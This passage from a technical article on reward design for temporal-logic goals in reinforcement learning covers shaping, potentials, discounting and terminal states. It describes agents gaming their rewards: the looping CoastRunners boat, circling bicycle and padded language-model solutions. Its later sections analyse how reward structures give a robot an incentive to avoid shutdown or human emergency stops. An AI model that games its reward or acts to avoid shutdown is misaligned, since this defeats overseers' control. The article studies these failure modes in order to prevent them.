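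Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for G p. A variant of their example shows why. A robot must press one of two buttons at every step. One is harmless, and the other breaks a vase with probability δ. Under G ¬broken, always pressing the harmless button has a value of 1, while always pressing the other has a value of 0, however small δ is. If δ is one in a billion, a million presses of the dangerous button have only a 0.001 probability of revealing the difference. For any N the designer chooses, a small enough δ makes that N useless.

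Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, independently showed that an LTL goal allows a guarantee of this kind exactly when, for some number H, the first H steps of every trace determine whether the trace satisfies the goal. "Deliver the coffee within 100 steps" qualifies, but F p, G p and GF p do not. For F p, their example gives an agent two actions that usually do nothing. With a small probability, one leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. Until the agent has seen one of these rare outcomes, it can only guess which action is which.

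Discounting does no harm for the goals that qualify, because the machine can wait until step H to give a reward of 1 for success. Every success is then discounted by the same factor γᴴ, so the return ranks policies by their probability of success.

These limits come from the goals themselves, so no choice of rewards can remove them. They also apply to average rewards, because a machine can turn G p into an average. In a robust translation, a policy with nearly the best return also has nearly the best probability of success. Alur and colleagues rule out any robust translation from G p to discounted rewards, even one that adds random exits to the environment as the ζ method does. A tiny change in the probabilities has little effect on discounted returns, but it can change which button is safe. Le and colleagues' translation to averages is robust, but it leaves the learning algorithm with the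 same sensitivity.

Guarantees become possible if the designer knows more about the environment. Wagner and colleagues calculate that an algorithm that can try any action from any state needs about B/ε² samples of each action in each state to come within ε of the best probability of reaching a goal. Here B is an upper limit on the expected time before a run settles into the states that it will keep revisiting. In the button example, this time is 1/δ, and the designer doesn't know δ.

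Recurrence goals need about 1/m + B/ε² samples, where m is a lower limit on the probability of any possible move within the parts of the environment where the agent can stay forever. With B = 100, ε = 0.05 and m equal to one in a million, reaching a goal takes about 40,000 samples and recurrence takes about 1,040,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Wagner and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. A move that happens once in a million tries can be the only way back to A, so whether a patrol route exists can depend on it.

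### Changing the logic so that lateness counts

The opposite approach is to change the goal until discounting is correct for it. In 2023, Alur, Bastani and colleagues, in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, studied a version of LTL in which each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. A trace no longer scores just 0 or 1:

- F p scores λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never holds.
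- G p scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails.
- "Not" turns a score x into 1 − x, "or" takes the higher of two scores, and "and" takes the lower.

All scores stay between 0 and 1 because the logic uses maximums and minimums instead of sums. The scores below use λ = 0.99 for every operator.

| Goal | Trace | Ordinary LTL | Discounted LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F delivered | delivery at step 20 | 1 | 0.82 |
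| G ¬broken | first breakage at step 1,000 | 0 | 0.99996 |
| GF at-A | at A every tenth step, starting at step 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| GF at-A | at A for the first 1,000 steps, then never again | 0 | 0.99996 |
| G p ∧ F ¬p | p first fails at step 69 | 0 | 0.50 |

The main gain is a PAC-MDP guarantee. With λ = 0.99, nothing that happens after step 459 can change a trace's score by more than 0.01, so the algorithm only has to plan that far ahead. It also doesn't need to tell the two buttons apart when δ is tiny. If δ is one in a million, always pressing the dangerous button scores 0.9999 on average, while always pressing the harmless one scores 1.

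That example also shows what the new logic loses, since the dangerous button still breaks the vase with probability 1. Discounted F p has the same value as a single discounted reward on arrival, so the robot still rushes when it should wait for the lift. The patrol goal changes even more, because long gaps between visits lower the score, especially early gaps, while abandoning the patrol after 1,000 steps barely lowers it. The formula in the last row of the table is a contradiction in ordinary LTL, but under the new logic an agent can score one half by keeping p true for 69 steps and then making it false.

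If the operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In one example by Alur and colleagues, the agent waits a random time in a first state, chooses how long to stay in a second, and then moves permanently to a third. The goal rewards an early, long stay in the second state but also an early arrival in the third. With factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the best stay is about 127 steps after a wait of 10 steps and about 475 after a wait of 50. The agent must therefore remember how long it waited, which has no upper limit. It is an open question whether an algorithm can always compute an optimal policy for a known environment.

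With one common discount factor, a finite reward machine can produce a discounted sum that exactly equals the formula's score, so the return lies between 0 and 1. But the machine for F p does this by repeatedly giving a reward of 1 − λ per step, so its undiscounted total grows without limit.

Discounted LTL is a sensible choice if the designer prefers early success to late success and late failure to early failure. If the coffee only has to arrive at some point, or the vase must never break, discounted LTL solves a different problem. A fixed deadline also allows guarantees and keeps the score at 0 or 1, but it can't express a patrol. As Alur and colleagues point out, on a finite trace GF p and FG p both mean only that p holds at the last step.

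### Goals and returns compared

The table below shows what a designer can achieve with each return. "Preserved" means that the translation is optimality-preserving.

| Goal | Total | Discounted sum | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any goal settled by a fixed step H | Bounded and preserved, with a reward for success at step H | Bounded and preserved, with the same reward | Bounded and preserved, with a reward at every step after H if the run succeeded |
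| F p | Bounded and preserved, with one reward on arrival | Bounded, but no machine preserves the optimum | Bounded and preserved, with a reward at every step from arrival onwards |
| G p | Bounded and preserved, with one penalty at the first violation | Bounded, but no machine preserves the optimum | Bounded and preserved, with a reward at every step before the first violation |
| GF p | Unbounded and not preserved, with a reward for every visit; with a random exit and one final reward, bounded, and preserved if ζ is close enough to 1 for the building | Bounded, but no machine preserves the optimum; discounting by visits preserves it if the factors are close enough to 1 for the building | Bounded; not preserved if the machine reads only labels, but preserved by Le and colleagues' machine, which also reads states and actions |

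## Progress bonuses and how they can be collected in circles

A single reward on delivery keeps the return between 0 and 1, but a robot that explores at random may take a very long time to earn it even once. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated running robot to go back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap. After 30 million steps and more than three days of computation, a standard learning algorithm did no better than random movement.

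Designers therefore often add bonuses for partial progress, which is called reward shaping. The idea comes from psychology. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of training a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and then for picking them up. The trainer changes the rewards as the dog improves, but a robot's reward rule usually stays the same throughout training, so the robot can keep collecting the early bonuses.

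### A bonus for every pick-up

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering a coffee, which ends the run, and 0.1 each time it picks up a cup. The office is ten steps from the coffee pot, and the robot can put a cup back in one step. With γ = 0.99, picking up a cup and delivering it is worth 0.1 + 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.00. Picking up a cup and putting it back forever earns 0.1 every two steps, which is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03, so the best policy is to stay at the pot and never deliver the coffee.

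A smaller bonus would help only if it were below about 0.018 for γ = 0.99, or about 0.002 for γ = 0.999. Under the undiscounted total reward, no positive bonus is small enough, because the machine has a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero.

The designer can add a machine state so that only the first pick-up earns the bonus, which caps the total at 1.1. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper about reward functions that language models write for other agents, warns that one-time milestone bonuses can still change which runs the agent prefers.

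If a progress bonus is too large, the robot may choose a plan that delivers coffee less often. Suppose one pot always has coffee, but the route from it to the office is dangerous, so the robot delivers only 60% of the time. A second pot is empty 30% of the time, but the route from it is safe, so the robot delivers 70% of the time. If delivery earns 1 and the first pick-up earns a bonus of 0.5, the expected totals are 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 for the first pot and 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05 for the second, so the robot chooses the first. With a bonus of 0.1, the totals are 0.7 and 0.77, so it chooses the second.

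### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments. The agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

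Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of states that has the goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, instead of −2 without the bonus. Repeating the pair enough times gives more reward than reaching the goal. Parr describes a similar failure with a soccer robot that receives a bonus for getting the ball. The robot vibrates against the ball, repeatedly touching it, and never tries to score.

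*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes another agent that collected reward by going in circles. It played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

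In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the boat's behaviour to a badly designed shaping reward. That explains the circling, but the comparison with the bicycle is imperfect because OpenAI used the game's own score, which did not directly reward progress around the course. If circling in the lagoon had earned the agent nothing, it would still have had little reason to race, so the designers would also have needed to reward finishing.

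### Bonuses that cancel

The bicycle's designers could have charged for riding away from the goal as much as they paid for riding towards it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following bonus to every step from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

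(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In the sum of discounted bonuses, the potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0. The bonuses then change the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Policies starting from the same state therefore keep their ranking, and a nearly optimal policy stays just as close to the best.

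To check one loop, let γ be 0.9 and the potential be 1 while the robot holds a cup and 0 otherwise. The robot picks up a cup, holds it for two steps and puts it back.

| Step | Event | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | picks up the cup | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 1 | holds it | −0.1 | −0.090 |
| 2 | holds it | −0.1 | −0.081 |
| 3 | puts it back | −1 | −0.729 |
| Sum | | −0.3 | 0 |

Parr notes that designers sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The bonuses in the table would then be 1, 0, 0 and −1. Their undiscounted sum is 0, but their discounted sum is 1 − 0.729 = 0.271, so the robot gains reward from every round. The factor in the bonus has to match the factor in the return, which is γ for a discounted sum and 1 for an undiscounted sum.

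Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, apart from changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. A different bonus, such as the small reward for the first pick-up, may still be safe in a particular building, but the designer has to know the building to be sure.

### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the best return the agent can get from each state. Then the best return in the modified task is 0 everywhere, and Parr points out that value iteration, started from estimates of 0, needs only one round. Nobody knows these returns in advance, so designers approximate them. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid where each step has a reward of -1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the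 best return from each state.

A second experiment has a temporal goal: the agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the final square. The environment state includes the number n of flags collected so far, much as the product includes the state of a reward machine. The potential is

Φ = −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the final square directly. With t = 20, each new flag raises the potential by 4. The agent can't collect the same flag twice, so the bonus marks real progress.

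A poor potential can waste training time by directing exploration to the wrong places, but it doesn't change the optimal policy. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives the bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with its Q-value estimates raised by Φ. For a broad class of exploration rules, the two agents also behave identically. The bonuses therefore act as an initial guess, which later experience can correct.

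### Where the run ends

When a run ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the total. Suppose the potential measures closeness to the office, and the top of the stairwell is right beside the office door. The potential is 0 at the start, 2 in the stairwell and 0 once the coffee has arrived. If falling into the stairwell ends the run, a robot that falls gets a total of 2, compared with 1 for a robot that delivers the coffee. The robot that falls keeps the bonus for getting close because the run ends before it leaves the stairwell.

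The remedy is that the potential must be 0 in every terminal state. The last step into the stairwell then cancels whatever the robot gained on the way, so the total reward is 0 for falling and still 1 for delivering. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits this remedy to Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

Giving all terminal states the same non-zero potential isn't enough when rewards are discounted. If that potential is 2 and γ is 0.9, failing on the first move earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Delivering on the twentieth move earns only 0.9¹⁹ + 2 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.38, so the agent prefers to fail immediately. A negative potential would instead give the agent a reason to delay ending the episode.

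Time limits cause the same problem. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that practical algorithms train on runs of finite length H, so the sum keeps the term γᴴΦ(s_H), which depends on the policy. If holding a cup has a potential of 1, then with γ = 0.99 and H = 100, a robot holding a cup at the cut-off gets 0.37 more than one with empty hands.

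Setting the potential to 0 at the cut-off removes this advantage, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* notes that all runs that miss the goal then have the same return, however close they came. Its method keeps the non-zero potentials and gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. This can be sensible early in training, but the designer then needs to check the final policy against the original reward.

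### Potentials from the reward machine

A reward machine records how far the task has progressed, so a program can derive a potential from it. Camacho and colleagues treat the machine as a small planning problem in which the agent can choose any set of labels at each step. Value iteration can then compute the value of each machine state, which is the highest discounted return available from that state.

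For the one-cup machine with γ = 0.9, the value is 1 when the robot is carrying coffee, 0.9 when it has none yet, and 0 in both terminal states. Camacho and colleagues use the negative of each value as the potential, which gives these bonuses:

| Event | Original reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Continues without coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
| Picks up coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Continues with coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
| Delivers | 1 | 1 |
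| Breaks a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| Breaks a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding the robot with 0.9 for breaking a decoration doesn't favor that choice, because every run gains the same amount. A robot that breaks a decoration on its first move gets 0.9 in total. One that waits forever without coffee gets 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. One that picks up coffee on its first move and delivers it on its second gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is 0.9 more than its original return. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly states that the steps in a loop may earn positive bonuses, but that no loop gains an advantage relative to the original objective.

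This depends on using the same discount factor for the return. If a designer keeps these bonuses but switches to the total or the long-run average, the robot gets a higher return by never finishing. Under the total, the machine fails the zero-loop check because waiting with coffee earns 0.1 at every step, and after 21 steps the robot has collected more than the 2 it would get for delivering. Under the long-run average, waiting forever earns 0.1 per step, while delivering and stopping earns 0.

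Camacho and colleagues tested the automatic bonuses in three simulated environments, with 30 training runs in each. The bonuses sped up learning in the office and in a crafting game inspired by Minecraft, but they didn't help in a world of moving coloured balls, where the agent used a neural network. Toro Icarte and colleagues later found the same pattern with more methods. In the office and the crafting game, the bonuses helped ordinary Q-learning and Q-learning with hypothetical experiences. The bonuses made every method worse when an agent had to learn ten tasks in the ball world.

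Wiewiora's result may explain this. In the office, Toro Icarte and colleagues started all estimates at 2, well above any return the robot could earn on the coffee task. Adding the negative potentials is equivalent to starting at 1.1 without coffee and 1.0 with it, which is much closer to the true values. A neural network's estimates usually start near 0, and the same potentials would lower them to about −0.9 and −1, below every possible return. The equivalence is exact only for tables of estimates, so for networks this is at most a partial explanation.

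The automatic potential also doesn't help much between events, because it depends only on the machine state. Every square in the building has the same potential until the robot picks up the coffee, so the bonuses can't guide the robot towards the pot, whereas a potential based on distance would.

### Graded reward monitors

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, provide guidance between events by letting labels take any value from 0 to 1. In their cart-pole task, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls steadily to 0 as the pole tilts to 0.209 radians, or about 12 degrees. "Not" and "and" work as in discounted LTL, while F p is the highest value of p so far and G p is the lowest. A finite machine with a few stored numbers tracks these values.

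At every step, the machine gives a reward equal to the formula's current value times a fixed weight. The weight for G balanced is 4. If the pole ever tilts to half the limit, the lowest value so far becomes 0.5, and this goal can never again earn more than 2 per step. For goals that the method classes as safety goals, a complete violation replaces all later rewards with a fixed number that is zero or negative.

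Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded monitors with monitors that use only true and false, and with each environment's standard hand-written reward. They scored how much of the task the agent had completed at the end of each training episode and averaged the scores over training. Five of their twelve environments show the range of results:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True/false monitor | Graded monitor |
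|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Cart-pole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor beat the true/false monitor in eleven of the twelve environments, sometimes by less than one percentage point. Frozen Lake is an exception to the paper's statement that graded monitors consistently match or outperform the others. Adalat and Belardinelli say that simple signals often suited small grids better, because straight-line distance ignores obstacles. The hand-written reward beat the graded monitor in nine environments, so graded monitors mainly benefit designers who would otherwise use a true/false formula.

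Because the monitor gives the formula's value as a reward at every step, it can create the same incentives as a repeated reward for F p. Suppose the label measures how close a delivery is to being finished, and its value is 0.9 while the robot waits outside the office. With γ = 0.99, waiting forever has a return of about 90. If the run continues after the delivery, delivering has a return of about 100, so the robot goes in. If the run ends on delivery, delivering has a return of only 1, so the robot stays outside.

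The designer could instead reward only the increase in the value since the previous step. For F p, the highest value so far never falls, so the total can't exceed 1 and walking in circles adds no reward. But the robot would then keep 0.9 for getting close, and would prefer a certain near miss to an 80% chance of delivering. To preserve the original goal, the machine must subtract the 0.9 when a run ends without a delivery, because terminal states must have zero potential.

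Similar arithmetic applies when a language model receives a score for each step of a written solution. If every step scores 0.9 and the trainer adds up the scores, five steps earn 4.5 and twenty-five earn 22.5, so the model gains by repeating itself. Rewarding only the change in score from one step to the next makes the total depend only on the first and last scores. Using the lowest score in the solution as the reward also removes the incentive to pad, because an extra step can never raise the minimum. However, this favours solutions with fewer steps, since each step is another chance of a low score, so the model may leave out steps that a reader needs.

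## What the agent has reason to do once the goal is reached

Once the coffee has arrived, the run may stop or continue. If it continues, the robot may get a reward of 0 at every step whatever it does, or its actions may still affect its reward. A stopped run and a run of zeros have the same return, so a learning algorithm doesn't distinguish between them, even though the robot keeps acting only in the second. If its actions still affect its reward, the robot may have a reason to keep itself running.

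### Zero reward is not an instruction to stop

When the one-cup machine reaches its terminal state, it gives no more reward, but the environment continues and the robot can still move. Every action now has a value of 0, so all behavior is optimal, whether the robot parks, wanders about or walks over a vase. It also has no incentive to avoid a shutdown or to cooperate with one.

In practice, the agent's behavior after the delivery depends on details of the program that nobody chose for this situation. A Q-learning agent usually stops updating its estimates at the terminal state, so the entries for "after the delivery" keep their identical starting values, and the program breaks the tie by, say, taking the first action on its list. A neural network outputs an action by extrapolating from situations before the delivery.

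Any other reward, however small, breaks the tie. Suppose the designer added 0.001 for every step on which the robot moves, to stop it getting stuck in corners early in training. This hardly matters before the delivery, since with γ = 0.99 even endless movement earns a discounted total of only 0.1, but afterwards it is the only reward left, so the robot keeps moving around the building for as long as the run lasts.

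If the robot should park, the designer has to make parking part of the task. Penalizing every move after the delivery, as in the earlier example, does this but leaves the total without a lower limit. Penalizing only the first move, by 0.1, keeps the total bounded. A robot that delivers and parks gets 1, and one that delivers and then moves gets 0.9. But after one move, even a mistaken one, the robot again has no reason to prefer parking to moving. Alternatively, the program can stop choosing actions when the "delivered" label appears, which is safe only if the label is right.

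### Rewards that last only while the robot is on

Now suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step from the delivery onwards. At each step there is a 1% chance that somebody switches the robot off, which ends the rewards. The robot can cut this chance to 0.1% by staying out of people's way.

Let h be the chance of a shutdown per step. The robot is still on after t steps with probability (1 − h)ᵗ, so its expected total from the delivery onwards is

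1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = 1/h,

and its expected discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

| Further reward after the delivery | h = 1% | h = 0.1% | No shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reward, total | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |
| Repeated reward, γ = 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Repeated reward, γ = 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| Repeated reward, γ = 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Single reward on arrival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

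The repeated rewards arrive regardless of where the robot is or what it does. It can affect their total only by changing how long the run lasts, so a robot that maximises this return puts all its effort into staying on. With γ = 0.99, it would give up any other reward worth less than about 41 to lower the risk of shutting down, although the goal was worth only 1.

The formula multiplies γ by the chance of surviving a step, so the risk of a shutdown acts like extra discounting. With γ = 0.9, the robot gains only 0.7 from the lower risk because it already gives little weight to the distant rewards a shutdown would take away. A designer who raises γ to keep the robot off the wet floor also gives it more reason to avoid shutdowns.

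If the robot instead maximises its long-run average reward, any constant risk of shutdown makes that average 0, because a shutdown eventually happens with probability 1. The robot therefore gains nothing by cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1%, but it has a strong reason to eliminate the risk permanently, which would raise the average to 1.

A single reward on arrival gives the robot a reason to avoid shutdowns only before the delivery. If the corridor takes 20 steps, the robot gets through with probability 0.82 when the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, and 0.98 when it is 0.1%. The lower risk raises its expected reward by 0.16, and no reduction in risk could raise it by more than 1. The robot's reason to avoid shutdowns comes from the goal itself, because a robot switched off in the corridor doesn't deliver the coffee.

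### Adding a constant to every reward

A general rule links bonuses and costs to the length of a run. If the designer adds c to every reward and a run lasts T steps, its discounted sum changes by

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

and its total changes by cT. With discounting, endless runs keep their ranking, as they did with step costs. If runs end at different times, a positive c favours long runs and a negative c favours short ones.

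The size of the effect is easier to see in the form

c/(1 − γ) − γᵀ · c/(1 − γ).

The term c/(1 − γ) is the same for every run, and the rest acts as a penalty of c/(1 − γ) when the run ends. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step has the same effect as a penalty of 100 for ending the run. A penalty of 1 per step has the same effect as a reward of 100 for ending it, which is why step penalties can give the agent a reason to fail quickly.

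Even a tiny bonus can spoil a task that ends on success. Suppose the delivery gives 1 and ends the run, and every step also gives c. Delivering on step T is better than never delivering if γᵀ⁻¹ exceeds γᵀ · c/(1 − γ), which simplifies to

c < (1 − γ)/γ.

The limit is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999. T cancels out, so a robot whose bonus exceeds the limit would stay outside even if the office were one step away.

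A bonus does no harm if the agent can prolong the run only by doing the task properly. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for a memory task in which the agent sees a sequence of k symbols and must reproduce it. The run ends at the first error or when the sequence is complete. Any non-negative bonus that depends only on what the agent has observed leaves the optimal policies unchanged in the version with frequent rewards, and also in the version with sparse rewards if γ is above (k − 1)/k. The coffee robot, by contrast, can prolong its run by waiting outside the office indefinitely.

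For other tasks, the designer can add a lump sum of c/(1 − γ) when the run ends, to stand in for the c that each later step would have added. Every run's total discounted reward then rises by exactly c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of runs stays the same.

### Survival bias and termination bias in experiments

A reward may contain a bonus that its designer never chose. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A classifier estimates the probability D that a step comes from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward increases with D. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. In both cases the reward is implicitly 0 after the run ends.

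To isolate the effect of the reward's sign, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained classifier that gave D = 0.5 for every step. The agent therefore received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls, the agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. The constant reward could only have taught the agent to stay upright, and some of the score probably came from that alone, since Hopper's own reward includes credit for staying upright.

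A positive reward fails when the agent should finish quickly. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. With the positive reward, it failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. This can happen because the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. Suppose the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can instead step back from state 2 to state 1, which earns it about 0, and collect the reward for the step from 1 to 2 again. With γ = 0.99, this detour increases the agent's return unless the reward for that step is less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. With the values the paper gives for the optimal classifier, the step's reward is about 63% of the goal's.

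Negative rewards, by contrast, give the agent a reason to end the run early. A third kind of reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative. Agents then often learn to end the run early instead of imitating the expert.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and traces both to the reward of 0 after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues replace that zero with a learned reward for the ended state, r_end, which adds γ · r_end/(1 − γ) to the last step's reward. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

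The fix has a weakness when a run can end in several ways. In Kostrikov and colleagues' version, the classifier cannot tell ended states apart, so a delivery and a fall into the stairwell would get the same learned reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that this can hinder learning if only some endings complete the task. A reward machine avoids the problem because it keeps "delivered" and "failed" as separate terminal states.

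*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports a newer test that adds the constant on purpose. An agent adjusts a setting of a search algorithm while the algorithm runs. The reward at each step is the improvement in the solution minus the number of evaluations used, plus a constant of ±1, ±3 or ±5. With positive constants, the agent failed completely on problems larger than size 50. With negative ones, it mostly found the theoretically recommended policy for sizes from 50 to 200. This fits the rule, since a positive constant rewards a slow search. But a negative constant also encourages exploration, which was the researchers' reason for adding a constant, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

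Some designers rely on survival bias. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to walk, gives a constant positive reward at every step to discourage runs from ending early. This is reasonable for walking, because a robot that falls over has failed. In a delivery task where the run ends on delivery, the same constant would give the agent a reason not to deliver.

### Death as a state with zero reward

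In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a version of the rule for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting. They show that for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives 0 reward forever.

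They then consider an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. In this theory, adding a constant to the rewards usually doesn't change the agent's behavior, but here the reward for being dead stays at 0 while the others shift.

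The proofs assume that at least one action has a value other than 0. Martin and colleagues exclude situations where every action has a value of 0 because the agent has no interesting decision to make. A robot with the one-cup machine is in this situation after the delivery, because being on and being off are both worth 0.

They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its own risk of death falls towards 0 as it survives longer, whatever the true risk is, because its experience never includes its own death. A robot that learned in this way from one long run might underestimate a 1% risk of shutdown and do little to avoid it. Training over many runs avoids this problem, because the data include the ends of earlier runs.

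### Time limits and off switches

Most training runs end because they reach a time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017) distinguishes a limit that is part of the task from one that only divides training into convenient pieces.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one example, the agent can stay in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, which an agent without a clock can't do. On Hopper, an agent with a clock and a limit of 300 steps learned to throw itself forward just before the end and fall. An agent with no clock and no discounting actively stayed in place and collected its bonus for being upright.

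If the time limit only interrupts training, the agent should learn as if the run had continued. The algorithm should move its value estimate for the last step towards r + γv(s′), as at any other step, where v(s′) is the estimated value of the state in which the run stopped. It should not move the estimate towards r alone. Pardo and colleagues used this correction to train a Hopper agent on runs of only 200 steps, and the agent then hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours.

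The correction works just as well for a reward that the designer may not want the agent to pursue for long. If the robot receives 1 per step after the delivery and γ is 0.99, the corrected estimate is 100, even if no training run lasted beyond step 200. So short training runs don't guarantee that the robot will soon stop pursuing the reward.

Treating a real ending as an interruption is also harmful. The one-cup machine ends the run at the delivery, so the target there should be 1. If the program adds γv(s′) anyway, and the estimate for the "delivered" state is still at its initial value of 2, then with γ = 0.9 the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

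A shutdown can go in either category, and the choice affects what the robot learns about it. Pardo and colleagues note that their correction suits any early end that the environment itself doesn't cause. Applied to the repeated reward, it gives

v = 1 + γv, so v = 1/(1 − γ) = 100

for γ = 0.99, whether the risk of a shutdown is 1% or 0.1%. The robot no longer learns any reason to lower the risk. This works only if the program can tell shutdowns from other endings, and only for agents that learn from such estimates. An agent that plans with an accurate model of the building, including the people who switch robots off, would still count the lost rewards.

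*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that learn from a human's emergency stops. Each stop ends the run and gives a reward of −1, and every other step gives 0. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander whenever it descended too quickly near the ground. An earlier method that trains agents only to avoid stops produced a lander that stayed away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues also reward the agent for staying close to its previous policy, which contains some information about the task. Their lander touched down successfully.

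### When the robot is not sure that it has succeeded

Now suppose the robot is only 99% sure that the coffee arrived, because it may have left the cup on the wrong desk. Each further delivery halves the remaining doubt. The goal is still F delivered, so one success is enough.

| Repeat | Doubt afterwards | Gain in the chance of success | Gain minus a cost of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.004 |
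| 2 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.00125 | 0.00025 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.000625 | −0.000375 |

Without a cost, every repeat raises the expected return, so the robot delivers coffee forever, even though all the repeats together add only 0.01. Discounting doesn't stop it, because each discounted gain is still positive. As with the vase on the wobbly shelf, the bound on the return limits how much the robot can gain but not how long it keeps going.

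The same holds for shutdowns. For a robot with 1% doubt, staying on is worth at most 0.01, so almost any competing reward would outweigh it. With the repeated reward and γ = 0.99, staying on is worth about 41.

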